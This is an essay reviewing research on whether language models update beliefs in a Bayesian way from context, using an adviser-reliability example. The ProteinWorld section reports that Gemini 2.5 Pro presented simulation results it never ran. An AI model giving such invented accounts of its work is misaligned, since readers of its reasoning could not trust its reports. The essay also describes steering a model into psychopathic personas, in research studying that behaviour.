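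A real conversation breaks many of the assumptions behind the proof. The proof assumes that the prompt's concept appeared in the model's training and that the examples are independent, equally long and separated by a neutral marker. In a conversation, the messages respond to one another, and the model wrote some of them. A counterpart can get tired, learn or set out to deceive, and in a group chat the model has to estimate the reliability of several counterparts. The theorem also covers only the model's top answer as the number of examples grows without limit, so it does not imply that the model's estimate will be 0.39 after three answers. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) makes the general point that Xie's result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

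### Known types and unfamiliar ones

The failure on unseen concepts matters for judging people, because people don't fall into five fixed types. Suppose a model's training included only the careful and guessing types of adviser, and the model is then shown answers from an adviser who is right 70% of the time. After 70 right answers out of 100, Bayes' rule with those two hypotheses puts the probability of "guessing" above 99.9%, so the model predicts that the next answer has a 50% chance of being right. More answers at the same rate would push the probability of "guessing" even higher and leave the prediction at the wrong figure. A model that followed Bayes' rule just as exactly, but started with every hit rate from 0 to 1 equally probable, would instead predict (70 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 0.70.

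Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call these two approaches the memorising predictor and the generalising predictor. The first has a prior over the tasks seen in training, and the second over the whole distribution those tasks came from. Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of problem. In the simplest, the network sees a series of balls from an urn and predicts the next one. They varied how many urns appeared in training and how long training lasted.

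With few urns, the networks ended up close to the memorising predictor, and with many they behaved like the generalising one. At intermediate numbers, they generalised early in training and memorised later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between fit and simplicity. Their formula for the log-odds of memorising over generalising is

γT^(1−α) × ΔL − C

where T is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor fits the training data, and C is the penalty for its greater complexity. The constants γ and α set how fast the evidence builds up. Early on, C dominates and the network generalises. As T grows, the better fit wins, unless there are so many urns that a list of them is very complex and hardly improves the fit. With three fitted constants for each kind of problem, the theory reproduced the networks' predictions almost perfectly, including under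 training conditions that they had left out of the fit.

Earlier researchers described the generalising networks as non-Bayesian because the best predictor for the training data is the memorising one. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the useful question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. That is fair, but calling a network "Bayesian" then means little, because a free choice of prior can make a great many predictors look optimal. Support for their theory comes from its fit to new conditions, a test it could have failed.

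Ordinary text contains speakers who vary widely in reliability, so one might expect a large language model to be nearer the generalising end of the range when it estimates an adviser's reliability. The urn experiments make this plausible but can't establish it for models trained on internet text.

### Why behaviour can change suddenly

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use a closely related equation to describe what happens within a context. In their main experiments, they filled the context of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, with up to 128 exchanges in which a user asks whether the assistant would make a given statement, and the assistant answers as a particular persona would. The five personas were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone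 who believes that life has no meaning. Each had 1,000 questions, and "yes" fitted the persona on exactly half of them, so a habit of agreeing would not help. Bigelow and colleagues then recorded the probability that the model gave to the persona's answer to a new question.

They combined this with steering, a kind of activation intervention that adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. The vector was the average difference between activations on answers that fit the persona and on answers that don't. Its strength, m, could be positive or negative. Their formula for the log-odds of the persona is

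log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a × m

where N is the number of exchanges. The constant b is the log of the prior odds, which is well below zero for a persona that the model rarely adopts. The second term is the evidence. If every exchange were independent evidence of equal strength, this term would grow in proportion to N. Earlier work had found that models learn from long contexts more slowly than that, so Bigelow and colleagues let each further exchange count for less. The third term reflects their assumption that the model represents the persona along one direction in its activations. Moving the activations along it should then add the same amount to the log-odds whatever the context contains.

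The model becomes more likely than not to answer as the persona when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = [−(b + a × m)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With the invented values b = −6, γ = 1.5, α = 0.5 and a = 2, the threshold without steering is (6/1.5)², or 16 exchanges.

| Exchanges | Log-odds, no steering | Probability of persona's answer, no steering | Probability with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
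| 4 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 9 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 36 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The first four exchanges add a total of 3 to the log-odds, as do the sixteen from the 10th to the 25th, but the first four raise the probability by about 5 percentage points and the later sixteen by 64. The curve that converts log-odds into probability is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so evidence that builds up smoothly can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. Steering with m = 1 lowers the threshold to about 7 exchanges, and steering with m = −1 raises it to about 28.

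Llama's behaviour followed this pattern closely for all five personas. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average, and the predicted thresholds correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. The formula did about as well on two other small models and on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which adopted the personas after only a few exchanges. Very strong steering broke the pattern and pushed the answers towards an even split between "yes" and "no".

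A sudden loss of trust in an adviser therefore need not come from a sudden change in the model's estimate. The adviser's last mistake may have been no more informative than the one before.

These experiments differ from the warehouse example more than the equation suggests. The hidden variable is which character the model should play, and the evidence is replies under the model's own name. Every exchange also supports the same character, so the experiments don't test how the model weighs a wrong answer against two right ones. Bigelow and colleagues fitted four constants to averages over many contexts, and a single conversation may fit the equation much less closely. Each successive exchange also counts for less, which departs from the simple Bayesian calculation. In the worked example, the first exchange adds 1.5 to the log-odds and the 36th adds only 0.13. That would make sense if the exchanges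 partly repeated one another, but here the discount comes from observed behaviour, not from Bayes' rule.

### What happens inside the network

An equation can fit a model's behaviour without describing how the model works, so several groups have looked inside networks on tasks where they can calculate the exact posterior. In one task from Agarwal and colleagues, a secret code assigns each of 20 symbols a unique partner, and a small transformer sees the pairs one at a time. After 12 pairs, the next symbol has eight equally probable partners, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. The network's uncertainty differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits on average. It could not have memorised the codes, because there are more than two quintillion of them.

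In a second task, the network had to track the changing state of a hidden Markov model. It stayed within 0.0001 bits of the exact answer at the length used in training, and within 0.03 bits on sequences two and a half times as long. However, each prompt began with the probabilities that defined the process, so the task did not test whether the network could learn them for itself.

A third task required the network to store pairs of items and retrieve one when given its partner. The transformer was right every time, while an LSTM did no better than chance. An LSTM is an older kind of network that compresses everything it has read into a running summary. A model with two advisers has a similar task, because it has to match today's warning to the record of the adviser who gave it.

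Agarwal and colleagues disabled parts of the network and examined its attention to work out how it solved the code task. An attention head in the first layer sets up a separate slot for each candidate, and later layers increasingly attend only to those the evidence has not ruled out. The feed-forward parts of each layer, which process one position at a time, seem to do most of the arithmetic. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), a companion paper, offers an explanation of why training produces this arrangement, but the general version of that explanation depends on unproved conjectures.

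#### The shape of a belief

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the posterior itself. They trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models whose workings they knew. An ideal observer of such a sequence holds a list of probabilities, η, for the hidden states. When it sees token x, it updates the list by

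η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and **1** is a column of ones that makes the new probabilities add up to one. With three hidden states, every possible belief is a point in a triangle, and a corner stands for certainty. For one process, the beliefs that an observer can reach form an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the network's activations and recovered the same fractal. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the pattern collapsed to the centre.

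A second process is a stricter test because many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next token and differ only in what they imply for later ones. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). An estimate of whether an adviser is careful or guessing would need the same property, because the difference may not affect the next word but may greatly affect decisions made next week.

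Bayes' rule takes the tokens in order, but a transformer's attention processes them in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer gets round this. Attention starts from the belief an observer would hold before reading anything and adds a separate correction for each token:

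belief ≈ π + Σ_s [P(state now | token s) − π]

Here π is the starting belief. The corrections fade with distance because the hidden state may have changed since the earlier token. If each state moves to each of the two others with probability 0.15, a correction is multiplied by 0.55 at each step. The sum ignores how tokens combine as evidence, so the feed-forward layer adjusts the result to approximate the correct posterior. The theory also implies that some processes need corrections that alternate in sign, which a single attention head can't produce because its weights are never negative. Transformers with one head did worse on those processes, and adding a second head fixed the problem.

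#### From toy networks to language models

These networks had all been trained on the kind of sequence they were tested on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead tested six ordinary open models. They gave each model up to 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model, without explanation, so it had to infer both the process and its current state. They had newly designed 30 of these processes. Linear probes recovered the belief state well, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the relevant part of the activations with the pattern for an unrelated belief, the models' predictions became much worse.

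This is the best evidence so far that off-the-shelf language models can form such estimates from context alone, but they needed a lot of it. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, and the main probes used only positions after 15,000, whereas the warehouse model gets one outcome a day. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models predicted well, so their success rate doesn't show how often models form such estimates.

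The evidence is weaker for text that reads like language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) steered a model along one of eight directions as it wrote ordinary prose, switching between neighbouring directions on a ring, and then trained a small transformer on that prose. A probe for the exact posterior reached an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.41 on the same text in a control network whose training text had used the same eight directions but jumped between them at random. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the current direction, and only a little from learning how the hidden variable moves.

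In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate how happy, sad or frightening a short story was after every sentence, on a scale from 0 to 10. The ratings rose and fell sensibly with the plot. Probes could predict them from activations recorded before the model had seen any question, with a typical error of about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model was tracking these qualities unprompted. Steering towards sadness raised the ratings for both sadness and anger, as one would expect if the model stores related emotions close together. But a sadness rating of 7 describes how sad the story is, not the probability that it is sad, and there is no Bayesian answer to compare it with. The ratings also apply to the whole story, not to one character in it.

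### Copying, gradient descent and recognition

Other accounts of in-context learning don't mention beliefs. One explains it by induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If "late" in the adviser's messages has usually been followed by "on time" in the log, an induction head will predict "on time" again. Wurgaft and colleagues treat induction heads as an account of *how* a network carries out a strategy, which leaves open what the strategy is. Predicting outcomes in proportion to their past frequencies can come very close to Bayesian inference. If a model starts with all hit rates equally probable, the exact Bayesian prediction is the past frequency after adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the record.

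A second account is that the network learns from its context by gradient descent, the method that adjusts weights in training, but applied to a temporary estimate held in its activations. Dai and colleagues argued in 2022 that GPT models do this implicitly, in a paper listed among the references of *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026). For the adviser, the procedure would keep an estimate h of the hit rate and change it after each answer by

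h → h + s(y − h)

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the step size. With a constant step, recent answers count for more than old ones. If the steps shrink as 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, starting from h = 0.5, the estimate is exactly the Bayesian one for a model that began with all hit rates equally probable. Gradient descent and Bayesian inference are then two descriptions of the same calculation.

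The third account is that the model only recognises a task it learned in training. Xie's theory is one version of this account, since its Bayesian inference chooses among concepts the model already has. The memorising predictor works the same way. Under these versions, the model cannot learn about a type of adviser that was missing from training.

The accounts become rivals once we fix the details, as the predictions for the adviser's next answer show:

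| Method | After one wrong answer | After 70 right answers in 100, in mixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, two known types | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Bayes' rule, all hit rates equally probable | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Copying past frequencies | 0 | 0.70 |
| Gradient descent from 0.5, constant step of 0.1 | 0.45 | Roughly 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the latest answers |

The model's early predictions show its prior, if it has one, and its later predictions show whether it can represent an unfamiliar adviser. Reordering the record can distinguish the constant-step method from the others.

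The sharpest disagreement is over whether models track a hidden cause or match recent surface patterns. Balcells and colleagues compared their models with predictors that use only the last few letters. The output of their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, was typically about as accurate as a predictor using the last three to five letters, so behaviour alone could not rule out that the model was only matching recent patterns. But for most combinations of model and process, the activations contained enough information for more accurate predictions than the model's output gave.

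The corresponding case in the warehouse example is an adviser who has been wrong about trucks and now gives advice about stock levels in different words. An attention head that copies what followed the same words earlier would find no match, but a model with an estimate of the adviser's reliability could apply it to the new advice immediately.

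## Whether models' updates obey the rules of probability

Nobody knows what prior a language model brings to a conversation, so it is hard to call any single estimate by the warehouse adviser wrong. But estimates that come from Bayes' rule must be consistent with each other in certain ways, whatever the prior is. Researchers can test for this consistency without knowing how the network produces its estimates.

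### Order and expected change

A predictor treats a sequence as *exchangeable* if it gives every reordering of that sequence the same probability. For an adviser whose type never changes, "right, right, wrong" should be as probable as "wrong, right, right". The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a predictor that treats an endless sequence as exchangeable makes the same predictions as a Bayesian inferring a latent variable, such as a hit rate. This holds even if nobody built such a variable into the predictor.

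Exchangeability implies the *martingale property*, which is that today's prediction equals the expected value of tomorrow's:

pₙ = E[pₙ₊₁ | first n outcomes]

Suppose a coin has an unknown chance of heads, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally probable at the start. After 7 heads in 10 flips, Bayes' rule gives the next flip an 8/12 chance of heads. If it lands heads, the prediction rises to 9/13, and if it lands tails, it falls to 8/13. Weighted by how probable each result is, the average is

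(8/12)(9/13) + (4/12)(8/13) = 104/156 = 8/12

Each flip changes the prediction, but before the flip, the expected change is zero. For the same reason, someone who expects, on average, to trust an adviser more tomorrow should already trust them more today.

The martingale property is weaker than exchangeability. The constant-step method from the last section, h → h + s(y − h), has it, because the expected change is zero when y is 1 with probability h. But the method's estimate depends on the order of the answers, which exchangeability doesn't allow. With h starting at 0.5 and a step of 0.1, a right answer followed by a wrong one gives 0.495, and the reverse order gives 0.505. So a model can pass the martingale test without being Bayesian about a fixed adviser, though failing the test rules out that it is treating the data as exchangeable.

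### Drift without new evidence

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test for this property. They imagine a drug trial with 100 patients that is half finished. A language model reads the first 50 results and makes up the other 50, many times over. The made-up results add no information about the drug, so the model's forecast after reading them should, on average, match its forecast after the first 50. If it doesn't, the model has changed its prediction merely by querying itself, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

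Falck and colleagues ran the test on coin flips, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short statements about symptoms and disease. They used models released between 2020 and 2023: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 often failed. Failures became common when they generated 100 more. On the bell-curve data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the medical statements. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

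The long runs are the weaker part of that evidence. A model that follows Bayes' rule except for a 1% chance of error at each flip will go wrong in 22% of runs of 25 flips and 63% of runs of 100. Falck and colleagues make this point and rely mainly on short runs. The failures on the bell-curve data and the medical statements occurred on short runs, so they are harder to attribute to occasional errors.

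Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, to answer the same commonsense question repeatedly in one context, and recorded its probabilities for the options each time. On average, these probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the context began with five answers sampled from separate runs. A steady average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. Still, the result suggests that much of the violation on such questions is temporary. If a model were asked to repeat its verdict on the adviser, the verdict might shift over the first few repetitions, with no new evidence, and then settle.

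### Poor priors and short memories

Falck's test can show that something is wrong, but not whether the prior or the update is at fault. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, using small open models from 2023 and 2024 such as Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Telling the models what percentage of the time a coin lands heads had little effect on those without instruction training, which mostly kept giving heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Showing them actual flips worked much better.

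Such a prior works like the imaginary answers in the last section, except that the numbers of heads, α, and tails, β, can differ. After k heads in n real flips, the prediction is

(α + k)/(α + β + n)

The uniform prior has α = β = 1, which gives the 8/12 above. A prior with α = 7 and β = 3 favours heads. After 3 heads in 10 flips, it gives a 0.50 probability of heads on the next flip, compared with 0.33 under the uniform prior. After 30 heads in 100 flips, the probabilities are closer, at 0.34 and 0.30 respectively. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' errors came mostly from poor priors, and that their updates were broadly Bayesian.

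That conclusion needs a qualification about memory. In one experiment the coin's chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% after 50 flips. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a fixed coin did not match the models' predictions, so Gupta and colleagues added a discount γ, which shrinks both counts before each new flip:

α → γα + 1 for heads, or γα for tails

and likewise for β. A γ of 1 means perfect memory. The best fit ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-trained Gemma to 0.91 for the instruction-trained Mistral. In the long run, the counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the first model behaves as if it had seen about one and a half flips and the second about eleven. Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight, but a model that gives 69% of the weight to the latest flip is hardly keeping a record.

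When an adviser's type never changes, such forgetting discards useful evidence. With a constant discount, the rule eventually becomes the constant-step method with s = 1 − γ, so it passes the martingale test but fails the order test.

### What order sensitivity costs

Models do change their predictions when someone shuffles the examples. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian inference, and ask how much worse it makes the predictions. They measure the cost in log loss, the penalty from training, and show that it splits in two:

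average cost of one ordering = cost of the averaged prediction + cost of not averaging

Suppose the Bayesian prediction is 0.667, and a model gives 0.60 when it reads the evidence in one order and 0.733 in the other. Neither prediction is Bayesian, but their average is, so the error in the average is zero. The error due to order is about 0.015 bits per prediction, compared with 0.92 bits of uncertainty in the coin flip itself.

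Chlon and colleagues tested the 2024 Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They mixed a small uniform component into the models' predictions to rule out extreme penalties. After 256 zeros and ones, these predictions scored only 0.020 and 0.011 bits worse, respectively, than the Bayesian ones. Averaging the predictions over different orderings of the digits reduced the gap to about 0.002 bits or less. The averaged predictions were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequencies, especially after only a few examples, when raw frequencies assign zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet.

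The sensitivity to order comes from the way a transformer encodes position. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at the beginning of each example, the variance across orderings fell by a factor of about 21, and the predictions got only slightly worse. The same change ruined performance on a task in which the first example had a special meaning. Small transformers trained with no position information were insensitive to order, up to rounding error. A conversation needs position information because a statement like "the adviser has improved lately" can't be interpreted without it.

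Log loss may also understate how much these differences matter for decisions. Suppose 0.60 and 0.733 are the chances that the adviser is right, acting on a wrong answer costs $100, and a check costs $35. At 0.60 the expected loss from relying on the adviser is $40, so the model should check. At 0.733 it is about $27, so it shouldn't. The order in which the model read the same record would then determine whether it should check, even though the order effect adds only 0.015 bits to the log loss.

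### Checking a model against its own likelihoods

For most conversations there is no agreed Bayesian answer, since nobody knows how probable a given remark is from a careful adviser. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, get round this by using the model's own probabilities throughout. For two hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, they compute

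Δ_expected = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

Δ_observed = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

Under Bayes' rule the two are equal. The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient*, or BCC, is the correlation between them over many cases:

BCC = Corr(Δ_expected, Δ_observed)

In one case, the speaker's favourite author is either Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is a remark that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to that remark after each name, and how much the remark shifts the model's odds between the names. They use separate runs so that neither answer is in the context when the model gives the other.

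The tested models came from five families, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. None had more than about 14 billion parameters or any training beyond pretraining. Scores generally rose with size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen and Llama models. But even the best models updated in the wrong direction in about a quarter of cases, and all of them updated too little. The slope of observed on expected updates was between 0.30 and 0.48, where perfect updating gives 1.

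The BCC is a correlation, so it can't detect updates that are all too large or too small by the same factor. Suppose a model makes every update 40% of the proper size. In the adviser example, it adds 0.24 to the log-odds after a right answer instead of 0.59, and subtracts 0.64 after a wrong one instead of 1.61. Its BCC is still 1, yet after two right answers and a wrong one it puts "careful" at 0.46 instead of 0.39. Detecting this error also requires the slope of the model's updates against the correct ones. Imran and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, that the probability of a string of words may be a poor measure of the belief that guides action. Sobotka and colleagues apply the BCC to stated and decoded beliefs in repeated games and find that it declines over the rounds.

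Updating consistently with its own likelihoods helps a model only if those likelihoods are good. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measures the "information processing gap", which is how far a model's update departs from the one Bayes' rule requires. The study compared several ways of having a model take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, and others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristics often did better on the task than exact Bayesian computation, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong.

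The adviser example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model wrongly assumes that a guessing adviser is right only 20% of the time. A right answer then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of "careful", and a wrong one 0.125. After two right answers and a wrong one, applying Bayes' rule exactly gives a probability of 0.72 that the adviser is careful, far from the correct 0.39. Updates 40% as large break the rule but give 0.59, which is closer to the correct value. However, departing from Bayes' rule does not always improve estimates. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) reports that models' estimates often got worse after they saw extra information.

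### Betting against a model

In 2026, Filbry and colleagues ran the broadest set of tests so far, including models that reason in writing before they answer. They began with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that are each fair by someone's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. If the warehouse model puts "careful" at 0.6 and "guessing" at 0.5, then by its own probabilities 0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the adviser is careful, and 0.50 is a fair price for one that pays 1 if the adviser is guessing. Together the tickets cost 1.10, but exactly one pays out, so buying both loses 0.10 for certain.

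Filbry and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 32B (2024), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and Gemma 4 31B (2026) for the probabilities of future events and checked the answers against three rules. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, a narrower event should never be more probable than a broader one that includes it, and two wordings of the same event should get the same probability. When each question had its own chat, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. For example, Gemini gave a Democratic win in the 2028 US presidential election 50%, and a win by anyone else 55%. When all the related questions were in one chat, Gemini broke a rule in 3 of 30 scenarios and Gemma in 1.

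The failure rate across chats is high partly because the scoring counts any discrepancy as a violation, even one percentage point, and the models' replies involved some random sampling. One pair of questions treated as equivalent asks whether courts will "block" a rule and whether they will "strike down" the same rule, but a temporary order can block a rule without striking it down. The low failure rate within a chat is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that can see it has just answered 50% only needs to subtract from 100. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules but have no persistent representation shared across chats. If so, two chats containing the same evidence about an adviser could imply different views of that adviser.

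### Guessing animals and classifying proteins

Their next test was the game 20 Questions, in which the model identifies an animal through yes-or-no questions. To get a Bayesian reference, they separately asked the model how probable a "yes" to each question was for each candidate, then multiplied the probabilities of the answers given. Suppose the model gives the answers so far probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for a penguin, and 0.9 and 0.2 for a duck. The products are 0.72 and 0.18, so if these are the only candidates left, the penguin should get 0.80. The researchers compared these results with the model's direct judgement of how well each animal fitted the whole record of questions and answers.

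ProteinWorld tests models' updates against a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model. It uses made-up proteins, with made-up attributes and experiments that measure them. The prompt gives the model the prior, every probability distribution and all the results so far, and the model has to give the posterior. In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute exactly, and the correct posterior can be calculated with a formula.

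In one example with four proteins, the measurement was −1.47. Two of the proteins would almost never produce that value. For the other two, the formula for the normal distribution gives likelihoods of about 0.354 and 0.012, so the probability of the first protein should be 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Gemma 4 31B gave it 0.643 when it had to answer at once. It picked the right protein, but with odds of less than 2 to 1 instead of about 29 to 1. With reasoning switched on, it worked through the formula for each protein and gave 0.967.

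Filbry and colleagues tested five open models from 2024 to 2026. Without reasoning, all five drifted far from the Bayesian answer after a few pieces of evidence, in both games. By the end, the probability they gave the correct answer was more than 30 percentage points lower than that given by a Bayesian agent that chose its own questions or experiments. With reasoning on, which only the three newer models allowed, they came close to the exact posterior in simple ProteinWorld however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent over 10 questions about animals. The remaining errors in the protein examples were arithmetic mistakes or cases where the model ran out of room before finishing. The models also used thousands of tokens rechecking answers that were already right.

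In the hard version, the attributes depend on one another and the experiments are noisy, so no simple formula gives the likelihoods. The usual solution is Monte Carlo simulation, which averages over many random cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this method without a hint. It had no way to run a simulation, but it reported results as though it had run one. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it made rough estimates from averages and ruled out two proteins entirely. With a tool for running Python code, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein.

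| Protein | Bayesian reference | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Glycorectin | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Luminase | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The zeros are the most damaging errors for an agent that carries its estimates forward, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. The invented simulation is more worrying to anyone reading the model's reasoning, because the reasoning describes a sound method but the figures did not come from it. Gemma 4's output contained no invented simulation, so not every model fails this way.

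These results contradict the earlier view that language models can't do Bayesian inference in context. But ProteinWorld gives the model all the information a textbook problem would. In the warehouse case, nobody tells the model that careful advisers are right 90% of the time, or which messages count as evidence. The 20 Questions game is closer to a conversation because the model has to supply its own likelihoods, and the improvement there was less complete.

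### Keeping the belief outside the model

An alternative is to have an ordinary program do the remembering. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) did this in *BED-LLM* for 20 Questions and for learning a user's taste in films. They had found that even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, often proposed answers that contradicted information it had already been given, and became overconfident early. Both problems got worse as the record grew. They also point out a basic inconsistency in how models assign probabilities. The probability of a particular hypothesis and answer occurring together changes depending on which the model picks first, whereas for a Bayesian it must be the same in either order.

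BED-LLM keeps an explicit list of hypotheses. On each turn, the model proposes candidates and judges whether each is compatible with every earlier answer. The program discards those that aren't and gives the rest equal probability. It then picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if one knew the hypothesis. In the paper's illustration, with famous people as the hypotheses, "European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01, because knowing who the person is would hardly help to predict the answer. On average, BED-LLM raised the success rate at 20 Questions by 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model.

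Filbry and colleagues repeated the comparison with three newer reasoning models. A single prompt that asked the model to do the whole procedure in its reasoning did as well as BED-LLM, and at some stages better. Filbry and colleagues still recommend keeping an explicit record of the agent's estimates, so that the estimates stay consistent across conversations and people can inspect them. For the warehouse, that record could be a table of each adviser's hit rate, which would stay intact if the user started a new chat, the conversation was summarised or the model was changed. The whole system would then do the updating, since the model would supply judgements and the program would store the result.

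### What a violation shows

People constantly break the rules of probability. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that models' probability judgements also break them, in systematic ways that resemble human errors. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) finds that both people and models depart from optimal Bayesian inference, and that reasoning moves models towards human strategies. If a colleague gives inconsistent odds, we still think she has an opinion of the adviser. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that someone can sincerely hold beliefs, and act on them, even though the beliefs don't form a consistent set of probabilities.

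Obeying the rules of probability doesn't establish belief either. A spreadsheet that multiplies the adviser's odds by 1.8 or 0.2 gives the same result in any order, has the martingale property and is never open to a Dutch book. But it has no belief about the adviser, and it would give the same figure if the same inputs came from coin tosses.

A violation counts against the claim that the model has a single estimate that only evidence can change, and some violations count more than others. A strange prior is not a violation. Giving recent answers more weight may be reasonable if advisers change, and small updates may be reasonable if the reports are unreliable. It is harder to defend an estimate that drifts while the model repeats itself, since nothing has happened to justify the change. It is also harder to defend giving the same adviser different ratings in two chats with the same record.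 These two failures suggest that the estimate depends on how the conversation runs as well as on the adviser.

### Updating or doing a sum

Gemma answered the protein problem with 0.643 at once and 0.967 after reasoning, and it is unclear which answer was its belief. One could say that the first was the model's own estimate and the second was the result of an exercise. On that view, Filbry's best results show that models can do probability exercises, just as a student can calculate the odds of a disease from a textbook table without forming an opinion about any patient.

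But people also update by calculation, and how they use the result seems to matter more than whether they worked it out in writing. A doctor who calculates on paper that a positive test means only a 10% chance of disease, and then tells the patient not to worry, has changed her mind, and the written calculation was part of how she did it. If she gets the same figure and orders surgery anyway, the calculation had no effect.

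By that standard, a model that writes "probability careful: 0.39" has updated if that figure then determines how it treats the adviser. A researcher could change the figure in the written reasoning to 0.85, leave the rest of the record unchanged, and see whether the model stops paying for checks. The model might instead notice that the new figure conflicts with the record and recalculate, which would also show that it uses the evidence. The estimate should also affect decisions that the calculation didn't mention, such as whom to ask about tomorrow's deliveries. It should persist, or be easy to recover, when the software deletes the reasoning between turns. Filbry's protein test gave the model the whole record again at each step, so it shows that the model can recompute an estimate but not that it can carry one forward.

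## When the model's own replies count as evidence

In most of the tests so far, the evidence came from outside the model, such as a coin flip or a protein measurement. In a conversation, the model writes about half of the transcript and then reads its own replies as part of the input. Those replies usually contain no new information about the counterpart, because the model wrote them using only what it had already read. But a text predictor may still treat them as informative, because in its training data the people who wrote the replies often knew things that the transcript doesn't show.

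### A technical reply to an unknown user

Suppose a user is equally likely to be an expert or a novice, and their first message gives no clue which. In the model's training transcripts, the people writing the replies knew the user, and they gave technical replies to experts 90% of the time and to novices 20% of the time. A model that has learned these patterns perfectly will write a technical reply with probability 0.55, the average of the two. Suppose the model does write a technical reply.

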